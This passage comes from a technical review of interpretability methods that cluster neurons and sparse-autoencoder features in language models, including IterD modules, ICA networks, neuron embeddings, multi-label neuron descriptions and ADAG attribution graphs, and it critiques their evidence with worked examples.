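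This is better evidence for parent–child pairs than firing patterns alone, but training towards the test makes a good score less surprising. Some pairs in the tree still failed the second condition. The labels are also only suggestive. In one example, a branch separates company names from a more general feature and then divides them further, but Cao and colleagues present such trees as qualitative observations. Their automatic scores evaluate features individually and don't measure whether a child's label is a special case of its parent's.

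Some families of features may not be hierarchies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that autoencoders cover continuous shapes in a model's activations with many local, partly redundant features. The weekdays in Team Steer's cluster could be neighbours on such a shape, with no general feature above them.

Concepts can also have several parents. Chanin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that broke down an "Einstein" feature into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A tree could place Einstein under only one of these. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes organising the many-to-many relations between concepts and features in a lattice, where a concept can have more than one parent. The evidence so far supports some local relations between general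 and specific features, but doesn't show that one tree can contain them all.

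## Groups of neurons that fire on the same texts in Qwen2.5

Team Steer clustered autoencoder features by their weights, without running the model on any text. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) clustered ordinary MLP neurons from all layers together, by the texts that activate them. They grouped the texts at the same time, so each group of neurons is paired with a group of texts that activate it. They call each pair a module and use its texts to work out what its neurons do.

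### The activation matrix

The method starts from a table $A$ with one row per neuron and one column per text. If text $j$ has $n$ tokens and $h_i(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at the $t$-th of them, the entry is the average size of the activation:

$$A_{i,j}=\frac{|h_i(1)|+|h_i(2)|+\dots+|h_i(n)|}{n}$$

Yu and colleagues then standardise each row by subtracting the neuron's mean over all texts and dividing by its standard deviation. An entry of 2 means the neuron's activity on that text is two standard deviations above its mean.

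These steps affect which functions the method can find. Averaging over tokens favours neurons that respond to a whole text, such as to its topic or language, because firing on one word in a 200-token text barely changes a neuron's average. Taking the absolute value hides the sign, so a neuron strongly positive on code and strongly negative on poems looks active on both. Standardising gives a neuron that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies a lot.

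### Activation modularity and balance

A partition $F$ divides the neurons into $K$ groups $U_1,\dots,U_K$ and the texts into $K$ groups $S_1,\dots,S_K$, and pairs $U_k$ with $S_k$. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. The activation modularity is the mean entry over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module:

$$\xi(F)=\frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{i,j}}{\sum_{k}|U_k||S_k|}$$

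Maximising this alone can give one very large module and many tiny ones, so Yu and colleagues multiply it by a balance score, the harmonic mean of the module sizes:

$$B(F)=\frac{K}{\sum_{k}\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}},\qquad \mathcal{L}(F)=\xi(F)\,B(F)$$

The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest modules. Splitting 100 neurons and 100 texts into two modules of 50 neurons and 50 texts each gives a balance of 2,500. If one module has 90 neurons and 90 texts and the other has 10 of each, the balance is $2/(1/8100+1/100)\approx198$. The uneven partition would need nearly 13 times the activation modularity to score as high.

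This can give a wrong partition a higher objective value than the correct one, even when the data contain no noise. In an example with 100 neurons and 100 texts, 90 neurons are active only on 90 of the texts, and the other 10 neurons only on the other 10 texts. After standardising, the 90 neurons have the value 1/3 on their own texts and −3 on the rest, while the 10 neurons have 3 on their own texts and −1/3 on the rest. The correct partition has $\xi=0.366$ and $\mathcal{L}=72$. A wrong partition puts 50 of the 90 neurons and 50 of their texts in one module, and everything else in the other. The second module then mixes two unrelated functions, and $\xi$ falls to 0.067, but $\mathcal{L}$ rises to 167.

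### Alternating reassignment

There are too many partitions to try them all, so Yu and colleagues use a greedy algorithm called IterD. It starts from a rough partition, such as one from k-means. It then keeps the text groups fixed and goes through the neurons. For each neuron, it computes $\mathcal{L}$ for all $K$ possible modules and moves the neuron to the best one before turning to the next. Then it does the same for the texts while keeping the neuron groups fixed. It repeats both steps until a full pass changes nothing.

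IterD never makes a move that lowers $\mathcal{L}$, so it ends at a partition that no single move can improve. As with k-means, this may not be the best partition overall, and a different starting partition or order of neurons can give a different result. In the example with 90 and 10 neurons, IterD would leave the correct partition even if it started there, because moving one neuron from the large module to the small one raises $\mathcal{L}$ from 72 to 79.

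### One row of results

The experiments used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The texts came from Infinity-Instruct, a collection of instructions for training chat models. Yu and colleagues kept only texts that clearly fit one of seven categories: coding, maths, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They drew 1,200 texts from each category, used 7,000 of these to find the modules and set aside the other 1,400 for testing.

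They compared IterD with k-means, a faster version of k-means that works on small batches, Ward's method, spectral clustering, and spectral co-clustering, which also groups rows and columns together. Before running these methods, they compressed the neurons' activation profiles with principal component analysis (PCA). For the slower methods, they first grouped the neurons into 10,000 small clusters, so a tree built this way would not start from single neurons. They do not explain how they grouped the texts for the methods that cluster only neurons, although $\mathcal{L}$ requires text groups.

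Apart from $\mathcal{L}$, they report a measure that they call informativeness. It describes each text by $K$ numbers, the average activation of each module's neurons on that text. A linear classifier then learns to predict the text's category from these numbers, and its accuracy on the 1,400 test texts is the score. Guessing would give about 14%. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B with ten modules, with $B$ and $\mathcal{L}$ in millions:

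| Method | $\xi$ | $B$ | $\mathcal{L}$ | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, support vector classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.747 | 17.2 | 12.9 | 69.1% | 72.4% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.631 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 69.6% | 71.9% |
| Ward | 0.624 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 72.6% | 72.3% |
| Spectral | 0.219 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.570 | 21.7 | 12.4 | 64.4% | 66.2% |
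| IterD | 0.784 | 26.5 | 20.8 | 74.3% | 75.3% |

Only IterD is designed to maximise $\mathcal{L}$, so its lead on $\mathcal{L}$ is not evidence of better modules. Most of the lead comes from balance, which is 54% higher for IterD than for k-means, while activation modularity is 5% higher.

IterD's modules are almost equal in size. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers of 11,008 neurons, or about 396,000 in total. With 7,000 texts and ten modules, the highest possible balance is about 27.7 million, and IterD reaches 96% of it. A typical module therefore has about 40,000 neurons and 700 texts. Equal sizes make sense for the texts, which came in seven equal categories, but there is no obvious reason why a network should use as many neurons for translation as for programming.

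Yu and colleagues also show a heat map in which each module's neurons are most active on that module's own texts. IterD searches for this pattern, so some of it would appear even in random data. Running IterD on shuffled activations would have shown how much.

The classification test is more independent, because the algorithm never sees the categories. IterD had the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations of model, classifier and number of modules. In the row above, with logistic regression, it classified only 23 more of the 1,400 texts correctly than Ward's method did, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. With 15 modules the lead is clearer, at 81.7% against 77.5% for the best rival. So the modules carry information about the kind of text, even for texts that weren't used to find them. But the test doesn't compare the modules with random groups of neurons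 or with the first ten principal components. The abstract mentions better performance in various downstream tasks, but the paper tests only this one, with two kinds of classifier.

### Names for the modules

Yu and colleagues named the modules with a single prompt that contained the top texts of each one. It explained that the categories came from neurons' activation patterns and asked a language model what the texts in each category had in common. For a partition into five modules, the answers were:

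- instructions that specify a task or a persona for a language model
- short, direct queries
- texts in languages other than English
- creative writing and narrative
- algorithmic and competitive programming problems

The names all describe prompts. A module for short queries might contain neurons that help answer questions, or neurons that respond to the formatting around every prompt, which takes up a larger share of a short text. The top texts are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

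The paper concludes that every module has an interpretable function, and that programming, mathematics and writing appear however many modules are used. But these were three of the seven categories that the researchers put in. The module names that refer to personas and non-English text are more interesting because they cut across the input categories.

Nobody scored the modules' names, and a language model asked for commonalities will usually list some, as ChatGPT did for BERT clusters that people had found uninterpretable. The texts are also ranked by an average over about 40,000 neurons, so thousands of them could do something unrelated without affecting the name. Checking random samples of neurons from each module, like the random samples used to check labels for clusters of tokens, would show how many neurons fit the name.

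### A hierarchy from three separate runs

Yu and colleagues also report a hierarchy of functions. With ten modules, one is named "Algorithmic Programming". With twenty, there are separate modules for debugging code and for software and system programming. Modules for creative, formal and professional writing likewise replace the single writing module.

But IterD produced these partitions in separate runs, so the neurons for creative writing need not come from the earlier writing module, as they would in a dendrogram, where each small cluster lies inside a larger one by construction. The similar names only suggest that they do. One could test this by computing, for each of the twenty modules, the share of its neurons that come from a single one of the ten, but the paper does not report this.

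The three writing modules in the partition into twenty are unlikely to be strictly nested within the single writing module in the partition into ten. If each partition were even, the three would have about 59,000 neurons together, at about 20,000 each, while the single module would have only about 40,000. The real sizes vary somewhat, but many neurons in the three smaller modules probably came from other modules in the partition into ten. The balance score also halves the typical module's size when $K$ doubles, so a broad name will tend to be replaced by narrower ones whether or not the network has a hierarchy.

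How the modules are spread over layers is better evidence of real structure, because the objective does not use the layer numbers. When Qwen2.5-3B is divided into ten modules, neurons for information retrieval and direct queries are most common in layers 1 and 2, those for algorithmic programming in layer 23, and those for role-playing in layer 26. A module for non-English text has most of its neurons in early and late layers, which would fit a model that converts other languages into an English-centred form and back.

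Yu and colleagues go further and suggest that information retrieval needs only the lower layers. The method cannot show this, because it assigns each neuron to only one module. If a neuron in a late layer helps with both queries and programming, but is more active on programming, the method assigns it only to the programming module. They describe this module as the neuron's primary function and propose looking for other functions afterwards, but do not do so.

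### Missing checks and a study that made them

Yu and colleagues repeated their comparisons on three models and four values of $K$, and they tested the classifier on new texts. They did not ablate a module, so it is unknown whether removing the programming neurons would harm programming more than writing. They also did not rerun the clustering on other texts or from other starting points to check whether it would group the same neurons.

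*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups autoencoder features that are active together, for concepts such as countries and relations such as "capital city". Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, an effect that coactivation alone can't show. Amplifying a group produced answers that fit the amplified concept instead of the prompt.

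The most thorough tests on neurons are in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, which links neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that matter for the same predictions. The researchers measured changes in the next-token prediction by KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. A group explains a prompt if, in some set of layers, removing the group changes the prediction a lot, but removing nearly all the other neurons instead changes it little. Removing nearly everything in those layers must also change the prediction a lot, since otherwise any group would meet the second condition.

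One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, plus four that matter for a large share of all prompts, gave 0.053. Groups of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for groups with shuffled members.

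Yu and colleagues' method would probably miss the six neurons. Nearly every English text of some length contains "an", so the neurons' average activation would differ little between topics. When a language model sorted the Llama groups by function, it put 42% of them under common phrases and only 9% under topics. The study examined only the last token of each prompt, and the labels are rough, but the labels suggest that many functions concern single words rather than whole texts.

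The Llama study also tested whether active neurons are the important ones. Its normal score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the activation would affect the prediction. In a smaller comparison, groups found with this score explained 9.9% of prompts. Groups found from activations alone explained 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. This casts doubt on Yu and colleagues' assumption that a large activation means a large effect. It does not test their method directly, because the Llama study selected the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer at one token rather than clustering averages over texts.

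### Independent component analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used a method that lets groups overlap. Brain researchers use independent component analysis (ICA) to find regions whose activity rises and falls together in a scan. The method treats each measured signal as a weighted sum of hidden signals that are independent of each other:

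$$x_i(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{ik}\,s_k(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the activity of unit $i$ at token $t$, $s_k$ is a hidden signal, and $A_{ik}$ is a weight, not an entry of the activation matrix above. A sum of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves, so the algorithm searches for the combinations of unit activities that are furthest from a bell curve. The units with large weights on one signal form a network.

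A unit can have large weights on several signals and so belong to several networks. In the worked example with six neurons, ICA could recover the months signal $a$ and the brackets signal $b$ if their distributions are not bell-shaped. Neuron 5, which equals $a+b$, would have equal weights on both signals, so it would join both networks. Neuron 6 would have a negative weight on $a$, meaning that its activation falls as $a$ rises. But standard ICA cannot find more signals than there are units, so it could not recover six features from four neurons.

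Liu and colleagues applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. Their units are the coordinates of each MLP's output, which they call neurons, rather than the hidden neurons that Yu and colleagues clustered. They extracted ten template networks from a large set of texts and then looked for similar networks in single texts. Two networks counted as similar if they shared more than 20% of their combined units. The texts were news, Wikipedia articles, maths and code. Seven of the ten GPT-2 templates had dozens of matches in at least three of the four types, but only three had dozens in all four. In Qwen2.5-3B only one template was common in all four types, and in ChatGLM3-6B all ten templates together had 19 matches. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few. This is possible, but larger models would also produce these numbers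 if they had no stable networks of this kind.

They then set networks to zero and measured the effect. These are some of the results for GPT-2 on AG News, a test in which the model sorts news articles by topic:

| Coordinates set to zero, out of 9,216 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.861 |
| A random 15% | 0.849 |
| Network 7 (15 coordinates) | 0.848 |
| Network 9 (15 coordinates) | 0.675 |
| Network 5 (36 coordinates) | 0.575 |
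| All ten networks (less than 2%) | 0.556 |

Some networks clearly matter far more than their size suggests, but for six of the ten, removal reduced accuracy by less than 0.03. The random control is also too easy to beat. If a few output coordinates always have very large values, ICA would tend to find them, and removing them would hurt performance on any task. A fairer control would remove the same number of coordinates, with similarly large values.

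The results for the larger models suggest that masking does general damage. With all ten networks masked, Qwen2.5-3B's score on AG News fell from 0.72 to 0, which is worse than guessing, so the model was no longer giving usable answers. When Liu and colleagues masked single networks in ChatGLM3-6B, some of its summaries turned into stray characters or repeated numbers. Such failures show that the model depends on these coordinates, but not that a network has a particular function.

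Keeping only the networks and masking everything else generally gave higher accuracy with finer decompositions. GPT-2 reached 0.846 on AG News with the coordinates from 128 networks, 9% of the total. The paper describes this as adding more networks, but each decomposition is a separate run, as with the modules in Qwen2.5, so a finer one can cover fewer coordinates. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, 256 networks covered 2,109 coordinates and 512 networks covered only 1,409, and accuracy fell from 0.778 to 0.609. Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B both scored exactly 0.6913 on CoLA with every decomposition into 64 or more networks, which is less impressive than it looks because both models probably gave the same single answer to every question.

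Members of the same group later applied ICA to MLP hidden layers. In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran it separately on each layer and deleted neurons outside the functional networks it found. After they removed 20% of the Vicuna-7B model, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 11.3 to 16.4, compared with 16.7 for a method that ranks neurons individually. At 30%, that method did better, with a perplexity of 24.8 compared with 26.0. They note that a neuron's networks can change with the sample of texts, so they combined the networks from many samples.

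Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, found that some networks keep their pattern of activity when a model is trained further. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on ten Wikipedia texts, using the outputs of whole transformer blocks. The best-matching of 4,096 pairs of networks had an average rank correlation of 0.95, which does not show that most networks keep their pattern. The pruning study proposes, as future work, having a language model explain the networks, as Bills and colleagues did for single neurons.

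## Neurons that belong to more than one group

Putting each neuron in a single group assumes that it has a single function, but the function a neuron seems to have can change with the texts used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at those that activated individual units most. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top ones began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

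Each unit was one coordinate of the 768-number vector that BERT's last layer outputs for a whole sentence, not an MLP neuron. Annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of 25 random units, but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. The units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

However, random directions in the same space produced patterns just as often, in 82% of cases, so the changing patterns do not prove that each unit has several functions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute them partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of the space, and partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The most extreme sentences of one dataset will therefore often resemble each other along any direction. Still, for 1.9% of the pairs of a unit and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the unit's activation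 in all four datasets, far more than would be expected by chance.

A label written from one corpus may be wrong for other text, and testing it on held-out text from the same corpus would not reveal this. For example, a label about songs could score well on new Quora questions but be wrong for text from other sources. Clustering neurons by their activations on one corpus adds to the problem, because the groups then also depend on that corpus.

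Neither more varied text nor a perfect clustering algorithm would prevent groups from mixing features when neurons really do have several functions. Suppose the four neurons in the earlier example, which represent six features in pairs, are grouped as {1,2} and {3,4}. Each group then has one feature that activates both its members. The other four features activate one member of each group, so each group responds to five of the six features.

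### Foote's neuron embeddings

Another approach is to look for groups inside a neuron. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, clusters the texts that activate a neuron according to which parts of the input caused the activation. The neuron embedding is the list of products of the neuron's inputs $h$ and weights $w$, before the neuron adds them up:

$$e=h\odot w=(h_1w_1,\ h_2w_2,\ \dots)$$

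The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Take a made-up neuron with weights (1, 1, 0). The first coordinate of its input is high for song titles, the second is high for dates, and the neuron ignores the third:

| Text | Input | Neuron embedding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song title A | (5, 0, 3) | (5, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Song title B | (5, 0, −3) | (5, 0, 0) | 5 |
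| Date | (0, 5, 3) | (0, 5, 0) | 5 |

The sum is 5 for all three texts, so the activation cannot distinguish them. With the raw inputs, the distance between the two song titles is 0.53, and the distance between song title A and the date is 0.74. With neuron embeddings, these distances are 0 and 1.

The method works in this example because each concept has its own coordinate. If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, the weights become (1.41, 0, 0) and all three texts have the embedding (5, 0, 0). The neuron still computes the same thing, but the method can no longer separate songs from dates. Foote argues that using the model's own vectors and weights reduces the risk of introducing structure that the model does not use. The choice of axes can still introduce such structure, because a model's concepts need not line up with its coordinates.

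Foote applied the method to GPT-2 Small with 10,000 texts. For each neuron, he kept up to 100 texts that reached at least 75% of its maximum known activation. He took the first 100 above this threshold, rather than the 100 with the highest activations, to include more varied behaviour. He then built a tree from the bottom up and cut it at a distance of 0.5.

One neuron in layer 7 has six clusters. Texts with the same most active word merge first, and these small groups then merge with others that express the same idea in different words. Foote considers all six clusters distinct behaviours, but two of them concern numbers of events and are closer together in the tree than the unrelated clusters. A higher cut could merge these two, so the number of behaviours depends on where the tree is cut. Another neuron's main behaviour has almost 50 times as many examples as its rare one, so someone who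 read ten random examples would have about an 82% chance of missing the rare behaviour.

Across all neurons, using neuron embeddings instead of the raw inputs reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. The clusters are tighter, but this does not show that they match separate functions. Branch heights in the clustering tree are average distances, so cutting the tree at 0.5 already keeps the clusters more than 0.5 apart on average. Multiplying the inputs by another neuron's weights would have been a useful control.

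### NeuronScope and the value of several labels

*NeuronScope* clusters written descriptions of a neuron instead of the texts that activate it. Its "agents" are mostly prompts to GPT-4o. Given one prompt, GPT-4o writes broad explanations of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly. Given the next, it splits these explanations into atomic conditions, each a complete sentence such as "This neuron activates when ...". An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, and HDBSCAN clusters them with a minimum cluster size of two. The sentence nearest the centre of each cluster becomes the cluster's first label.

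A refinement loop then gives GPT-4o the earlier labels and their simulation scores and prompts it for better labels. Each round produces eight candidates and keeps the best, and the loop runs for up to five rounds. In a test on 20 neurons, the scores had mostly stopped rising by the fifth round.

The main experiment used the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The ranges in this table cover the four layers:

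| Model | Clusters per neuron | Score without refinement | Score with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Refinement raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. This was the only ablation, so the contribution of the splitting and clustering is unknown. The abstract claims higher correlations than single-pass baselines, but the table compares the method only with the same method without refinement. The comparison with single descriptions from another method covers five Llama neurons and has no scores.

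The examples suggest that the number of clusters is a poor measure of how many functions a neuron has. For a neuron in layer 5, the single description lists eight US towns, most of them in contexts that mention a university. *NeuronScope* gives the same neuron three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These labels describe one function at three levels of generality.

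Clustering can also lose one of a neuron's functions. For another neuron, the broad explanations included words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", and the splitting step kept them as separate conditions. None of the six final labels mentions calculation, and three are about comments or the "#" symbol in code. HDBSCAN may have treated the conditions about calculation as noise.

Refinement could even undo the separation. For a neuron like neuron 5 in the worked example, a perfect label for one of its two functions would score only 0.71, and a label that covers both would score higher. The paper's formula avoids this by scoring each label only on texts for its own function, but the paper doesn't explain how it assigns texts to clusters of descriptions.

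*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) has the scored comparison with single descriptions. Its method embeds 1,000 strongly activating excerpts per neuron with a sentence encoder, divides them into five clusters by k-means, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster. Unlike Foote's method, this groups excerpts by their overall meaning, even if the neuron responds to only one word in them. To score a label, the researchers generated texts that fit it and estimated the probability that the neuron is more active on one of these than on a control text. A useless label should score about 0.5. These are the results for GPT-2 XL neurons:

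| Labels | Best of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the neuron's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written for random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of a neuron's five labels scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single labels from Bills and colleagues. Having five attempts accounts for much of that gap, since the best of five labels taken from other neurons scored 0.65. The average of the five labels was no better than the single label. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.52, slightly below the 0.55 of a different single-label method. Comparing the best real label with the best label from other neurons is fairer, and the difference does support the clusters. But it shows only that at least one label usually fits well, not that the neuron has five functions, since the method always produces five labels, even for a neuron with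 one function.

### Splitting languages by single linkage

It is easier to judge a clustering inside a neuron if the possible groups are known in advance. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses seven languages. For each MLP neuron, the researchers recorded how its gate activation (the output of the activation function) was distributed in each language. They then measured how much the distributions $p$ and $q$ of every two languages overlap:

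$$S=\int \min\bigl(p(v),q(v)\bigr)\,dv$$

Overlap ranges from 0 for completely separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. The method divides the languages into two sets so that the largest overlap between a language in one set and a language in the other is as small as possible. This is single-linkage clustering, stopped at two clusters. Suppose English and French overlap by 0.9, English and Japanese by 0.2, and French and Japanese by 0.3. The best division of these three languages separates Japanese from the other two, with a largest overlap of 0.3 between the sets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method accepts a neuron if the largest overlap between its two sets is at most about 0.40, and labels it with the smaller set.

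It selected 3,626 of about 459,000 neurons, 654 of them for more than one language. To test them, the researchers replaced their activations with the average for the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted Wikipedia text. These are some of the increases in loss:

| Neurons labelled | Number of neurons | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 1.47 on English |
| Chinese | 27 | 0.01 on Chinese |
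| Chinese and Japanese | 232 | 1.24 on Chinese, 0.92 on Japanese |

Allowing a neuron to be linked to more than one language makes a large difference here, since 93% of the neurons linked to Chinese are also linked to another language. Causal evidence also supports the labels. Replacing the activations of single-language neurons raised the loss on their own language by an average of 1.20, while shifting the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by only 0.013.

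The choice of linkage mattered a lot in the worked example, but average and complete linkage selected nearly the same single-language neurons, probably because the method accepts only neurons with a wide gap between the two sets of languages. For 50 of the selected neurons (1.4%), the larger set also splits clearly. In one type, Chinese and Japanese separate first and then English separates from the rest, but the label mentions only Chinese and Japanese. The selected neurons may also be complex in ways the method would not detect. For example, a French neuron could respond to several unrelated French words.

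### Splitting neurons or sharing them between clusters

One way to put a neuron with several functions into several groups is to cluster its parts. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) turn these parts into working units in image models. They multiply the outputs of the previous layer by the neuron's weights, as in Foote's method, and cluster the results with HDBSCAN. Each cluster gets a subunit with a share of the neuron's weights. The shares add up to the original weights, so the subunits sum exactly to the neuron's value before the activation function. *PURE* (2024) used k-means to split image-model neurons into "virtual" units, but these had no weights of their own.

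With subunits, a neuron equal to $a+b$, like the one in the worked example, could be split into its months part and its brackets part. Each part could then join the right cluster without connecting the two clusters.

Splitting neurons into parts makes the clustering problem much larger. *NeuronScope* finds roughly five parts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which would turn the model's 459,000 neurons into about 2.3 million parts. Storing the distances between all pairs of neurons in one layer takes about 0.8 GB, and storing them for all pairs of parts would take about 20 GB. A pipeline that labels every part before clustering would also need 2.3 million labels. Clustering the parts by their activations would avoid this, since only the final clusters would need labels.

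Foote's embeddings cannot be pooled directly for this purpose, because each neuron multiplies the input by different weights. The parts need a shared description, such as their activations on the same texts or their written labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* sorts the written labels from GPT-2 XL into 50 larger clusters with names such as "Legal and Administrative Affairs". Each neuron has five labels, so it can belong to up to five clusters. But a wrong label would put the neuron in the wrong cluster, and labels with similar wording may describe different functions.

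If the number of parts is uncertain, it is probably safer to choose too many, because clustering across neurons can group together two parts with the same function but cannot separate two functions that share a part.

The alternative is to keep each neuron whole and let it belong to several clusters, as independent component analysis does. The number of units stays the same, and each cluster still needs only one label, but the pipeline has to store a membership weight for every neuron in every cluster. With 459,000 neurons and 50 clusters, that is about 23 million weights. Someone also has to decide how large a weight must be to count as membership.

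Some soft clustering methods make each neuron's weights add up to one. They would give a weight of one half for each cluster both to a neuron that responds to months and brackets and to a neuron that responds to neither but is equally far from both clusters. Weights that need not add up to one, such as the neuron's correlation with each cluster's average, can distinguish these cases. They still don't show whether months or brackets activated the neuron on a particular text, so the texts given to a labelling model for the months cluster may include some that activated the neuron because of their brackets.

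## Clustering neurons by cause and effect: the ADAG pipeline

ADAG, the pipeline from Arora and colleagues, clusters only the neurons that contribute to a model's answers to one kind of prompt, such as questions about state capitals. A neuron that responds to both months and brackets is therefore less of a problem if none of those prompts contains a bracket. But the labels describe what the neurons do on those prompts, so they may not hold for other text.

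### Attribution graphs and supernodes

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at a particular output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the internal units that mattered and the candidate next tokens. Each edge is weighted by how much one node contributed to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs from a "replacement model", in which a transcoder replaces the MLPs. A transcoder is a network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs only partly reveal the steps behind an output.

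A graph can contain hundreds of units, so researchers combine those that seem to play the same role into supernodes. The standard example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer it, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A readable graph might have one supernode for Texas and another for saying a capital. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. ADAG tries to automate this step.

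### Circuits made of neurons

ADAG can work with other units, but Arora and colleagues use ordinary MLP neurons. They defend this choice in a companion paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers had turned to autoencoder features because they expected a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, to involve too many neurons. The companion paper tests this expectation on subject-verb agreement, where the model should, for example, prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

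To test a circuit $C$, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measure how strongly the model still prefers the correct verb, $m(C)$. They compare this with the intact model, $m(\text{all})$, and with a model in which every neuron is at its average, $m(\varnothing)$:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all})-m(\varnothing)}$$

If the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 when every neuron is set to its average value, and 3.6 when only the neurons outside the circuit are, faithfulness is 0.9. The opposite test sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the rest alone, which should give a value near 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons was close to perfect on both tests, and circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller.

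The improvement came from two changes to earlier methods. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, and using the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers think this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to carry separate features. The second change was a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, called RelP, which ADAG also uses.

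But a sparse circuit can still be hard to interpret. On the Dallas question, the tracing returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups by hand. They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. Patel and colleagues later applied their own grouping method to raw neurons, and it placed only 22% of them in a supernode, compared with 60% of transcoder features.

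According to its automatic description, one of the 23 neurons fires on "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing only this neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions, an effect the description doesn't mention.

### Input and output profiles

ADAG describes each neuron in a prompt by two lists of numbers. Let $h$ be the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the vector for input token $i$, and $y_j$ the model's score for candidate next token $j$. The input profile has one entry for each input token, and the output profile has one for each candidate:

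$$\text{Attr}_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i},\qquad \text{Contrib}_j=h\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial h}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much of the candidate's score comes from the neuron. ADAG normally uses the five highest-scoring candidates and keeps only neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of those candidates' combined score.

These estimates are exact for a linear network, where contributions add up. RelP makes the network behave more like one by fixing each nonlinear part at the value it had on that prompt. A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its input by one of these fixed factors. If the sums are 3 and 4 and the factor is 1, the activation is 12, but the input profile would add up to 24 because the gradient counts the product once through each sum. RelP halves the gradient to correct this.

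RelP also holds constant the attention pattern, which is how much each token draws on each earlier one. It therefore doesn't count any effect a neuron has on the answer by redirecting attention. Arora and colleagues suggest attention as a possible third profile, but they have not studied it for MLP neurons.

### Distant causes and effects

People usually interpret a neuron by looking at the tokens on which it fires most strongly and the next tokens its output weights directly favour. Arora and colleagues say that both kinds of evidence have a locality bias. A neuron could fire on "Answer:" because the word "Dallas" came ten tokens earlier, and its main effect could be on a later word. The text around "Answer:" would include "Dallas" but wouldn't show that this word caused the neuron to fire.

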